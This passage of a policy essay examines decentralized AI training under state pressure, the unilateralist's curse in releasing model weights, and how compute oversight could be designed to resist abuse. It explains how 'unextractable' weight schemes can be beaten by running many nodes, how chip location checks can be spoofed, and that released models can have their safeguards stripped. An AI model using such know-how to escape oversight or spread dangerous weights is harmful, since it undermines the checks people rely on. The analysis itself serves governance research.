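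Piracy hasn't gone away either. The tracking company MUSO counted 216 billion visits to pirate sites in 2024, but most were to sites that stream films from central servers. Even people willing to break the law mostly chose streaming because it was more convenient than a decentralized system like BitTorrent.

### How AI training compares

| | Bitcoin mining | Tor | BitTorrent | Decentralized AI training |
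|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity of hardware | High: three companies make over 99% of the machines | Low: ordinary servers | Low: any computer | High: advanced chips from a few companies, under export controls |
| Visibility of power use | High at large sites, low at small ones | Negligible | Negligible | High for a cluster, low for each small contributor |
| Bandwidth | Tiny | Moderate | High, but without deadlines | High, and delays slow the run |
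| Tolerance of lost participants | Very high | High: connections take another route | High while every piece survives | Limited: the run slows, and a split model can lose fragments |
| Identifiable coordinator | Unnecessary, but pools have one in practice | Yes, outside the censoring countries | Unnecessary, though index sites help | Yes, in every run so far |
| Participants' motive | Payment in bitcoin they can sell at once | Privacy and access; most relays run on goodwill | Free films, music and software | Usually tokens or a share in a future model |

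AI training most resembles Bitcoin mining, since both need specialized machines and a lot of electricity. But when miners leave, Bitcoin automatically makes mining easier and the network soon works as before, while training a model takes the same amount of computation however many machines are left. If a network lost 38% of its computing power, as Bitcoin did in June 2021, at the start of a 100-day training run, the run would take 161 days. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would use about 30% more compute by the end of that 61-day delay.

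AI chips would be worth moving or hiding. The mining machine in Cambridge's cost example sells for about $6,300 and draws 3.5 kilowatts. An H100 has sold for around $25,000 and draws 0.7 kilowatts, so it is worth about 20 times as much per watt. The Chinese example suggests that a government can't reliably find small sites from their electricity use. Sales records or internet traffic would work better. Each participant in Covenant-72B, the most successful decentralized run so far, sent about 2 gigabytes around every 20 minutes, a regular pattern that an internet provider could look for.

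About 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, nearly the share of Bitcoin mining that China had in 2019. If the US government banned Americans from contributing to a decentralized training run, moving their hardware abroad would be harder than it was for the Chinese miners, who needed only a country willing to take their machines. American owners would also need a US export license for many destinations.

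Reliance on payment is another weakness. Bitcoin lost about half its value between October 2025 and mid-2026, and hashrate fell 12% from its peak in December as owners switched off older machines without any ban forcing them to. Listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts to supply computing for AI and similar work, because it pays better than mining. The owners Long hopes to attract with payment could move their hardware just as easily if a large AI company paid more, and a government could make the network's tokens hard to sell by pressing exchanges to drop them.

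### Who survives and who gives up

People often say that networks survive state pressure while intermediaries and casual users don't. These three cases support only part of that.

Bitcoin, Tor and BitTorrent survived worldwide, but they are famous partly because they survived. Gnutella, another file-sharing network without a central server, did much worse. Most of its users relied on a single program, LimeWire, and in October 2010 a US court ordered its maker to disable it. The research firm NPD found that 9% of American internet users were downloading music through file-sharing networks at the end of that year, down from 16% three years earlier. Gnutella's protocol still worked, but most people weren't interested in finding another program that used it.

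None of the three faced a joint ban by all the major powers, either. China expelled Bitcoin miners whom the United States accepted, and Russia blocks Tor, which the US government has helped to fund.

Intermediaries also have a mixed record, because new ones elsewhere often replaced them. Foundry mined its first blocks at the end of 2020 and became the largest mining pool about a year later, after the Chinese ban. AntPool, which belongs to a Chinese manufacturer, is still second. The Pirate Bay survived most of its prosecutors' efforts, but KickassTorrents did not.

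Most casual users left, but not always because of state pressure. Home bitcoin miners gave up years before the ban, largely because industrial machines made home mining unprofitable. Many BitTorrent users left for something better. Tor in Russia is the clearest case of a state keeping people away from a tool by making it tedious to use.

Driving away casual users achieves some aims but not others. A record company or a censor can be satisfied if 95% of people give up. A government worried about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon can't be satisfied with that, because the few who persist may include the people it fears. Losing casual users is also a problem for decentralists, because a network that only experts can reach may protect dissidents but does little to stop a few companies from deciding what AI everyone else uses.

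### Training, running and sharing a model under pressure

**Training.** A decentralized run could probably survive a ban in a country that supplied a small part of its chips, though it would be slower and its organizers would need copies of the unfinished model elsewhere. The run probably couldn't survive determined opposition from the United States, which has most of the compute, influences where new chips may go and can threaten the organizers directly. Even if some contributors carried on in secret, they would fall further behind the labs. Bitcoin took about six months to recover, with nearly all its machines intact and willing hosts abroad. A training network couldn't count on keeping its machines or finding such hosts.

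Private use of a banned model would be very hard to stop. A small model runs on an ordinary computer, and a server able to hold one of the best open models draws about 14 kilowatts, as much as four mining machines. If miners in China can hide gigawatts of mining by splitting it into small operations, a company could hide one such server. Offering the model to the public is riskier because users have to be able to find the service, and a censor can pose as a user. Tor's bridges have the same problem. A banned model would probably keep a small, persistent group of users and lose most of the rest, especially if legal services were cheap and good.

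BitTorrent is direct evidence here, because people already use it to share model weights. In March 2023 someone leaked Meta's LLaMA model as a torrent, about a week after Meta had offered it to approved researchers. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating. The French company Mistral released its first model as a torrent that September. The compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 1.5 terabytes, would take about 33 hours to download at 100 megabits a second, which is slow but feasible. People would still need a trustworthy source for the file's fingerprint, since anyone can publish an altered model under the same name, and a government that couldn't remove the real weights could try to make them hard to find by publishing many fakes.

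## Why many independent developers may release what most would hold back

Nobody can reliably recall a model's weights once people are sharing them over BitTorrent, so it matters who decides whether to publish them. If many developers can each decide alone, the most optimistic of them in effect decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth expects more benefit than harm and goes ahead. Everyone has to live with the result, even though no country acted selfishly.

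Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. The highest bidder is often the person who has overestimated the item's value the most.

### How one mistake decides the outcome

Suppose an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action would do more harm than good. Each of N actors estimates V with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let V be −1, and let the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor then mistakenly acts only if their error is above +1, which happens with a probability p of about 0.16.

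Each actor avoids the mistake with probability 1 − p. Because the errors are independent, all N avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With five actors this comes to 58%, and with twenty to 97%, though each is as careful as before.

A quorum changes the result completely. If three of the five must agree, the harmful action goes ahead only when three, four or all five make the mistake at once:

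10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.03

Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. If V is +1, each actor wrongly rejects the action 16% of the time, so at least one of five blocks it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

| Who decides | A harmful action (V = −1) goes ahead | A good action (V = +1) doesn't happen |
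|---|---|---|
| One designated actor | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five | 58% | 0.01% |
| Three of five | 3% | 3% |
| All five | 0.01% | 58% |

### From training to release

A pooled training run needs many contributors, so one optimist can't carry it out alone. This requirement works like a quorum only if the run needs a large share of the people who could join. Suppose a run would be harmful, 20 people must join, and each potential contributor independently has a 16% chance of misjudging it as safe. If only 40 people have suitable machines, the chance that at least 20 of them misjudge it is less than one in a million. If 1,000 people have suitable machines, about 160 will misjudge it, and the run will almost certainly get the 20 contributors it needs.

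The Pluralis-8B run had room for only about a tenth of its applicants at a time, so this kind of quorum probably wouldn't have stopped it even if the model had been dangerous. Contributors also have to decide whether to join before training has shown what the model can do, and some may care more about the pay. They can still leave if tests during the run show something alarming, and the run stalls if enough of them leave.

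Anyone with the weights of a finished model can publish it alone, so the unilateralist's curse applies fully here. All of Covenant-72B's 70 or more participants had full copies. If 70 people held a harmful model and each decided independently whether to publish it, the chance that at least one would do so is more than 99.99%.

After publication, it also takes only one person to strip out the safeguards and share the altered version, and thousands of people may be able to do it. Among that many, someone is likely to make even a mistake that looks obvious to nearly everyone else. If V is −3, a single actor misjudges it about once in 740 times. The chance that at least one actor misjudges it is about 3% with twenty actors and 74% with 1,000.

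### Weights that nobody holds in full

Long's design would keep the quorum in place after training, since many participants would have to agree to any harmful change. This works only if nobody can take the weights for themselves.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prevent that. The model is split into stages on different machines, but an attacker could still leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every stage. To stop this, neighboring stages keep changing their weights in ways that cancel out. One stage multiplies its last set of weights by a random matrix T, and the next stage multiplies its first set by the inverse, T⁻¹.

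If each stage had a single weight, 6 in the first and 2 in the second, together they would multiply a signal by 12. If the first stage then multiplies its weight by a random number, such as 5, and the second divides its weight by the same number, the weights become 30 and 0.4, which still multiply the signal by 12. But an attacker who copied the 6 last week and the 0.4 today gets 2.4. The stages delete the random number after using it and later repeat the process with a new one, so weights copied at different times don't work together.

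The method seems to add little overhead. With a model of about a billion parameters, changing the weights every 30 seconds slowed the model by about 3%, and 10,000 changes had almost no effect on its output. Training small models this way worked as well as ordinary training. But Long and colleagues simulated everything on a single machine, so nobody knows yet how the method would perform on a real network.

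It also gives less protection than the word "unextractable" suggests. When Long and colleagues put together mismatched pieces of a model, the result was at first no better than an untrained model. Repairing it took at least 60% of the compute needed to train it from scratch, while Long's original standard was 100%. If the same share held for a run that cost $140 million, a thief with every piece could rebuild the model for about $84 million. Hardly any of the contributors could afford that, but a government or a large company could.

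An attacker with enough machines can avoid the repair, because pieces from the same moment fit together. If a network has seven stages, as Pluralis-8B did, and assigns machines to them at random, someone who secretly runs 20 machines has about a 70% chance of holding all seven stages at once, however large the network is. With 100 stages, they would need about 500 machines for a 50% chance. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that any attacker is small, which is reasonable for a huge model with many stages but less so for the models Pluralis has trained so far.

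Pluralis hasn't yet shown that the method works in a public run. Avraham and colleagues write that the Pluralis-8B run "was not decentralized." The company had a copy of every stage, so it could decide alone whether to release the model. Pluralis trained a 13-billion-parameter model in September 2026, but its *What is Agora?* doesn't list the work on unextractable weights among the research behind its training system.

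If the method did work, it would bring back the consent problem in an emergency. Long and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders couldn't inspect or disable the weights, which would let people host harmful services without fear of a takedown. If twenty groups each held enough machines to keep a dangerous model running, all twenty would have to agree to stop it. If each group misjudged the danger 16% of the time, at least one would keep the model running 97% of the time.

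### How well the assumptions fit

The calculation assumes that everyone wants the same outcome and that only their estimates differ. But a ransomware gang that removes a model's safeguards isn't trying to serve the common good, and a company may publish weights to win customers. When a model has many holders, some will have motives like these, so the calculation probably understates the risk of a harmful release.

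People also disagree about what counts as harm. When they do, V has no single true value, so more careful estimates wouldn't settle the dispute. In 2024 Long listed removing political censorship and changing the "safety profile" chosen by the original developers among the useful things people do with open models. A censor would call the first harmful, and a safety researcher might say the same of the second.

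Developers read the same papers and use the same safety tests, so they often make the same mistakes. If half the variance in each actor's error is common to all five, the chance that at least one goes ahead with the harmful action is 41%, down from 58% when errors are independent. But the chance that three of them agree to it rises from 3% to about 11%. If they all make exactly the same error, the chance of the harmful action is 16% under every rule in the table. Shared errors therefore weaken both the curse and the case for a quorum. A reader's comment on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay criticizing the idea, describes an extreme case in which 90% of a population take their view from one guru, so the majority represents a single opinion.

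**Irreversible release.** The unilateralist's curse is milder for actions that people can undo, such as offering a model as a service, than for publishing weights, which is irreversible. It also matters less if an equally capable model is already public or soon will be. It is most serious for the first release at a new level of capability, especially if that capability is dangerous.

The essay argues that people who defied the majority, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this may be true, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably disapproved. But they suggest that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the unilateralist's curse could have been a useful correction. Neither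 point helps much in judging the release of model weights, because companies now often win praise and customers by publishing them.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, makes a better case for worrying less about the curse. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should usually pass it on despite some doubts, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong thinks institutions that provide such checks often keep the curse under control, but he makes exceptions for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he expected all three to apply to future AI. He also thought small companies had less need to worry because regulators could deal with their products afterwards, but that reasoning doesn't work for a small company that publishes model weights.

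### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who could act alone should reduce how often they do so by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They can share their evidence first, require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting, or defer to the group even if they still disagree with it. They might defer by following existing laws, holding a majority vote, or imagining how such a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines.

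Requiring a higher estimate of an action's value before acting helps even if the actors can't communicate. In one of the paper's examples, four actors do best if each acts only when its estimate is above 1, instead of above zero. The chance that at least one of them takes a harmful action (V = −1) then falls from about 50% to 9%, though they miss a good one (V = +1) about 6% of the time.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that sensible people would hold back anyway, because an actor's choice matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others presumably think it a bad idea. But if everyone holds back for that reason, nobody can infer the others' opinions from their inaction. The best each person can do alone is to act on a favorable judgment only some of the time. For 15 people who are each right 75% of the time, the best rate is about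 15%. They would then release something harmful about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they always followed their own judgment, and fail to release something good about 18% of the time. If they instead shared their judgments and took a majority vote, they would get either case wrong less than 2% of the time.

Laws can require developers to defer, but they usually apply only in the country that passes them. If each country decides for itself whether its companies may publish a model, the rules of the most permissive country determine what is available worldwide.

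### One gatekeeper's errors

Decentralists can object that a single gatekeeper replaces many people's errors with one person's, which nothing averages out. Bostrom and colleagues concede that letting the tallest member of a group decide would lift the curse but wouldn't protect anyone from that member's mistakes and biases. In the table, a single gatekeeper allows the harmful action 16% of the time, five times as often as a majority of five.

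Self-interest makes this worse. Suppose a gatekeeper stands to profit from a harmful release and so overestimates its value by 1. The release now goes ahead half the time, almost as often as when any one of five unbiased actors can make it. If the same person were instead voting with four unbiased people, the release would go ahead only 7% of the time. A gatekeeper who wanted to keep out a competitor could underestimate a good release and block it half the time.

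This is a strong argument against a single gatekeeper, but it supports requiring a quorum rather than letting everyone release what they like. It also applies today, when several labs can each release a model alone. Long argues that fear of falling behind pushes labs into short-term decisions at the expense of safety. If that pressure made each of five labs overestimate the value of a release by 1, at least one would release a harmful model 97% of the time. A vote among the five would still approve it half the time, because they would all be biased in the same direction.

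A quorum needs members with different interests, whether it governs a shared model or a regulator. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among only those able to act can leave out people who stopped working on a technology because they thought it too dangerous. A network that gives votes only to people who supplied compute would have the same problem, since anyone who thought the model too dangerous to build would probably not have joined.

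## Designing compute oversight that its own operators cannot abuse

Some researchers want governments to keep overseeing compute but make that power hard to abuse. Sastry and colleagues, who made the best-known case for compute governance, also call it a "double-edged sword" that could infringe on civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. Hackers could attack a remote off-switch, and spies could steal a database of who is computing what. Companies may also try to use the state's new powers against their competitors.

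They propose five guardrails:

1. Leave out small-scale AI computing and chips that aren't made for AI.
2. Collect as little private information as possible.
3. Control compute in advance only where the harm would be too great for anyone to pay for afterwards.
4. Review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
5. Write limits and procedures into law, including court review, public reports, internal inspectors and protection for whistleblowers.

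A regulator loses little for now by exempting small-scale computing. AI chips for data centers made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so an agency could monitor every data center AI chip and ignore phones and laptops. The exemption would also leave networks of gaming cards unmonitored. Sastry and colleagues accept that governments might need other tools if such networks became a serious way to train models.

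The legal safeguards would have to prevent most of the abuse, but Sastry and colleagues give them only two paragraphs and don't explain who would stop an agency that ignored the safeguards.

### What an overseer could do

The powers that people group together as compute oversight differ greatly in how much damage an abuser could do:

| Power | Example | How someone could abuse it | What the target can still do |
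|---|---|---|---|
| To see | A register of chips and their users | Find a critic's cluster, or leak trade secrets | Keep working |
| To deny | An export license | Keep new chips from a developer | Use its existing chips and go to court |
| To switch off | Chips that need a renewable license to run | Stop a company or a whole country at once | Very little until the chips work again |
| To change the rules | A software update or a new threshold | Put any of the other powers to a new use | Object, if it finds out |

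The power to change the rules is the most dangerous because it can be used to create the other powers. An agency that can update the software that reports a chip's location might later send an update that stops the chip from working. A safeguard therefore has to cover what an operator could later make a system do, as well as what the system does when installed.

### Finding a chip by timing its reply

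A location check relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a reply reaches a server in Singapore two milliseconds after the server sent the number, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away and can't be in China. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only by copying the key to another machine near the server.

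A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, since the network may be busy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not a data center in Singapore from one across the strait in Malaysia. But Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do the job for under $1 million over several years.

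Timing reveals where a chip is but not what it computes, so it is about as limited as monitoring can be. Nvidia's version, software called Fleet Intelligence, collects more. It combines signal delay with data from the servers and already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on November 30, during the smuggling scandal, Nvidia announced it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Nvidia gave no start date.

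Nvidia is imposing this requirement as a supplier, and no statute limits what it may do with the data. A neocloud that suspects misuse can complain to Nvidia or try to buy its chips elsewhere.

### Checking a rule without seeing the work

Sastry and colleagues hope that a regulator could one day learn whether a training run complied with the rules and nothing else about it. Nuclear weapons inspectors have developed something similar, called an information barrier, which confirms a fact about a warhead without revealing its design.

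Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit that could work this way for AI:

1. During training, software on the chips regularly saves the model's weights and computes a short fingerprint of each saved copy.
2. The developer gives the inspector the fingerprints, which don't reveal the weights.
3. The inspector picks random stretches of the run.
4. A cluster that both sides trust repeats those stretches and compares the results with the fingerprints.
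5. The cluster reports only whether the record was genuine and the run kept to the rule.

An inspector can check a training run without repeating much of it. If 1% of the recorded stretches are false, 300 random checks will find at least one of them 95% of the time, but ten checks will do so only about 10% of the time. A developer could also train on chips it never declared, so inspectors would need to sample chips as well as records.

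Limiting an inspector to yes-or-no answers protects privacy only if the permitted questions are public and the inspector can't add to them alone. Otherwise the inspector could ask "Is this customer working for the opposition?" as easily as "Did this run exceed the limit?", and 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one person out of a million.

### Seven keyholders

Under some designs, chips would accept a new restriction only after several parties had signed it with their own cryptographic keys. Suppose five of seven keyholders must sign, and each has an independent 20% chance of being controlled by someone who wants to abuse the system. The abuser would control at least five keyholders about 0.5% of the time, compared with 20% if there were only one keyholder.

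The drawback is that the system may fail when people need it. If each keyholder is unavailable 20% of the time, because of a lost key or a political quarrel, at least three are missing about 15% of the time, and a necessary restriction doesn't go through.

| Signatures needed, out of seven | Abuse succeeds | A needed action fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 15% |
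| 6 | 0.04% | 42% |
| 7 | 0.001% | 79% |

How many keyholders should have to agree depends on what happens if they do nothing. In several designs Ansari describes, each chip stops when its license expires or, in one version, slows to 1% of normal performance. If five of the seven keyholders had to renew the licenses every month, there would be an 85% chance that at least one renewal would fail in the first year. Someone could also shut down everyone's chips by controlling just three keyholders, enough to block a renewal. Owners are much safer if chips keep running unless five keyholders agree to stop them, but the keyholders might then fail to stop a dangerous model in time.

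These figures assume that the keyholders go wrong independently. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that one government can pressure all seven at once, perhaps by threatening their businesses. Abuse then succeeds at least 5% of the time, ten times as often as before, and appointing more keyholders within that government's reach can't bring the risk below 5%.

Putting keys out of a government's reach does help. A government that can compel four of the seven keyholders needs only one more, and at the same 20% rate it has a 49% chance of getting one. If it can compel only two, it needs three of the other five, and the chance falls to 6%.

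The United States once tried dividing keys between holders who were not very independent of each other. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government listen with legal authorization. The plan split each chip's key between two agencies so that neither could listen alone, but both agencies answered to the same president. Few people wanted the chip, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed how users could keep the encryption and block the government's access.

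The internet's domain name system is a more successful example. Since 2010 its operator, ICANN, has required at least three of seven outside volunteers to take part whenever it uses the system's most important key. The arrangement has worked, although a jammed safe delayed one session for several days in 2020. The volunteers come from many countries, but both sites where the key is kept are in the United States, so the mix of nationalities might offer little protection if the American government decided to interfere.

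AI chips would add another difficulty, because their designer also supplies the software that runs on them. If Nvidia could install an update that skipped the signature check, a government with enough influence over Nvidia wouldn't need any keys.

### Which of these designs exist

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026, some months before Nvidia announced its tracking requirement. With that added, the main ones stand roughly as follows:

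| Design | Status |
|---|---|
| Export licenses and refusals by cloud companies | In use |
| Physical inspection of data centers | Technically ready, but labor-intensive |
| Location checks by signal delay | In use by Nvidia |
| Software that recognizes AI training from power use and network traffic | 95% accurate in tests; nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to fool it |
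| Proof of what code a single chip ran | Built into Nvidia's H100, but for cloud security, not for policing the chip's owner |
| Yes-or-no proof about a whole training run | Research |
| Operation counters and off-switches that resist tampering | Detailed proposals, no working prototype |
| Chips or training runs that need several parties' keys | Proposed, no prototype |

Operation counters would make it possible to enforce a compute threshold without relying on the developer's own figures. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in January 2027, the counters would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

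A government can therefore track chips well before it can prove that it is doing nothing more than tracking them. Shared keys are even further off. Ansari notes that nobody has settled who would choose the keyholders or what should happen when one doesn't respond. Until such designs exist, law has to provide most of the restraints on an overseer.

### Legal limits on the overseer

The simplest restraint is to make the agency's orders public. When Commerce restricted Anthropic's models by private letter in June, other companies couldn't compare their treatment with Anthropic's. A law could require the agency to publish every order within days, with its legal basis and a summary of the evidence, and keep only genuine secrets in a classified annex.

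An expiry date helps most when combined with court review, because a short order like the one in June can end before a court rules. American surveillance law lets the attorney general approve an emergency wiretap of a suspected foreign agent without a judge, but requires the government to apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would make the government go to court instead of leaving that to a customer. The rule would also have to give the company a hearing, because the surveillance court usually hears only the government and approves most of its requests.

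A purpose limit has to be specific enough for a judge to tell when an agency has broken it. "National security" is too broad, as became clear when the chip controls drifted toward trade and industrial policy. A better limit would specify which chips an agency may track and who may see the register, and would forbid officials from trading approvals for money or favors.

Legislators can also review an agency's decisions themselves, which is part of what Congress was considering in December.

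### Three chip bills in Congress

Congress was about to add three bills on chips to the annual defense bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, summarizes them:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
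- **The Chip Security Act** would make Commerce require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allies would have 150 days to align their own rules. Negotiators softened it, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a complete ban.

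By mid-July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three bills, and the Senate's defense bill was due to include them, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Nvidia and AMD then lobbied the White House to remove or soften the provisions, Mills reported in September in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026). The scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent improved the bills' chances, lawmakers told The Straits Times in November (*Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*, 2026). On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, agreed to include all three. They were not yet law, and the final defense bill's text was expected within days.

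In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered the House a version of the Chip Security Act that contains several good limits (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It covers only data-center chips and doesn't apply to chips inside the United States. Exporters could satisfy it with audits or sworn inventories, without tracking software. The Commerce Department would have to consult the public and send reports to Congress.

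The text also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require anything that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." But this doesn't clearly forbid Commerce to require an off-switch, and it leaves all of Commerce's other powers intact. Within two years, Commerce would have to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, and could then require those it found appropriate. An official who wanted an off-switch could cite that authority. Congress could prevent this by replacing the statement with one that forbids Commerce to require an off-switch.

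Other parts of the text would give officials more discretion. Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and could set different requirements for different companies. It could also waive the rules if they hurt American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met, though it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. Those limits on the waiver are useful, but no similar limits apply to the power to treat companies differently, which an official could use as leverage in bargaining.

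Court review would also be limited. The 2018 export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency in court. Huizenga's text extends that exemption to chip security rules. A company could still argue that an order was unconstitutional or exceeded Commerce's legal authority, but it would be much harder to argue that Commerce had ignored the evidence.

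**The AI Overwatch Act.** Congressional review is a check on an agency that is too generous to an influential company. With 30 days' notice, Congress could have questioned the H200 licenses before the chips left, instead of investigating afterwards. But since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has generally been able to overturn an agency's decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. In 2019 it voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. Review of chip licenses would probably also work mainly through publicity and delay.

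The review also applies only when Commerce intends to permit a sale. Congress could block a license that Commerce wanted to grant, but it would get no new power to overturn a refusal or an order like the one that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. Decentralists worry at least as much about refusals and orders as about lax licensing.

### New weaknesses and distrustful buyers

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in 2025 that off-switches and back doors in chips would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. Nvidia had sales to protect, but the security argument is sound. If one secret can disable every chip of a certain type, a thief, a spy or a careless employee can disable them too. Experience with secure hardware isn't encouraging, because researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, the protected area in Intel processors that is meant to keep secrets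 even from a machine's owner. Some off-switch designs also build one signature method permanently into the chip, which looks risky now that Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in algorithms that protect the internet.

Ansari answers that a chip doesn't have to be tamper-proof. Breaking into chips one at a time is too slow to unlock thousands of them, so it may be enough if tampering leaves traces that an inspector can find. Such traces are a good defense against owners who want to escape a restriction, but they help less against a government that abuses one, because a state could have a hidden weakness added to every chip during design or manufacturing.

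The objection is much weaker against location checks, which don't need the power to stop a chip. But they still create a valuable list of chip locations, and their software may have flaws. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce must study both the cost of any stronger mechanism and the vulnerabilities it might introduce.

Foreign buyers have a different complaint, which is that the United States would track their chips but not its own, under rules made by people they can't vote for. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that the chip had a back door. When the three bills moved forward a year later, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has its own reasons to discourage American chips, but a friendly government could also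 reasonably ask who else might use a tracking system, and for what.

Shared control would address part of this complaint. Ansari compares it with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with the host countries' consent and can't shut down their reactors remotely. A country might accept inspectors and a register it helped to run, but still refuse chips that a foreign government could shut down.

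### What a later legislature can undo

Decentralists can object that a legislature can repeal any safeguard it wrote. US census answers were confidential by law until Congress lifted that protection in 1942, during the war. In 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, who had answered the 1940 census under a promise of confidentiality. A register of AI chips and their users would carry the same risk, however good its original privacy rules were.

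The census example is a reason to collect less data and delete it sooner, since no later law can expose records that no longer exist. It is a weaker argument against legal safeguards in general. Repealing a law takes a public vote, which gives opponents time to organize and companies time to sue or move, while an official who can change a secret rule alone can do so without that delay. Agreements between countries would add some protection, because one legislature couldn't release keys held abroad.

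Unlike a register, an off-switch needs hardware that a legislature can't add to chips already sold. If today's chips have no off-switch, and their owners can refuse software updates, a future government that wants one will have to wait years for new chips to replace them. It could still order data centers on its own territory to shut down, which already works without special hardware. It would be much less able to stop chips smuggled abroad, including any running a dangerous model.
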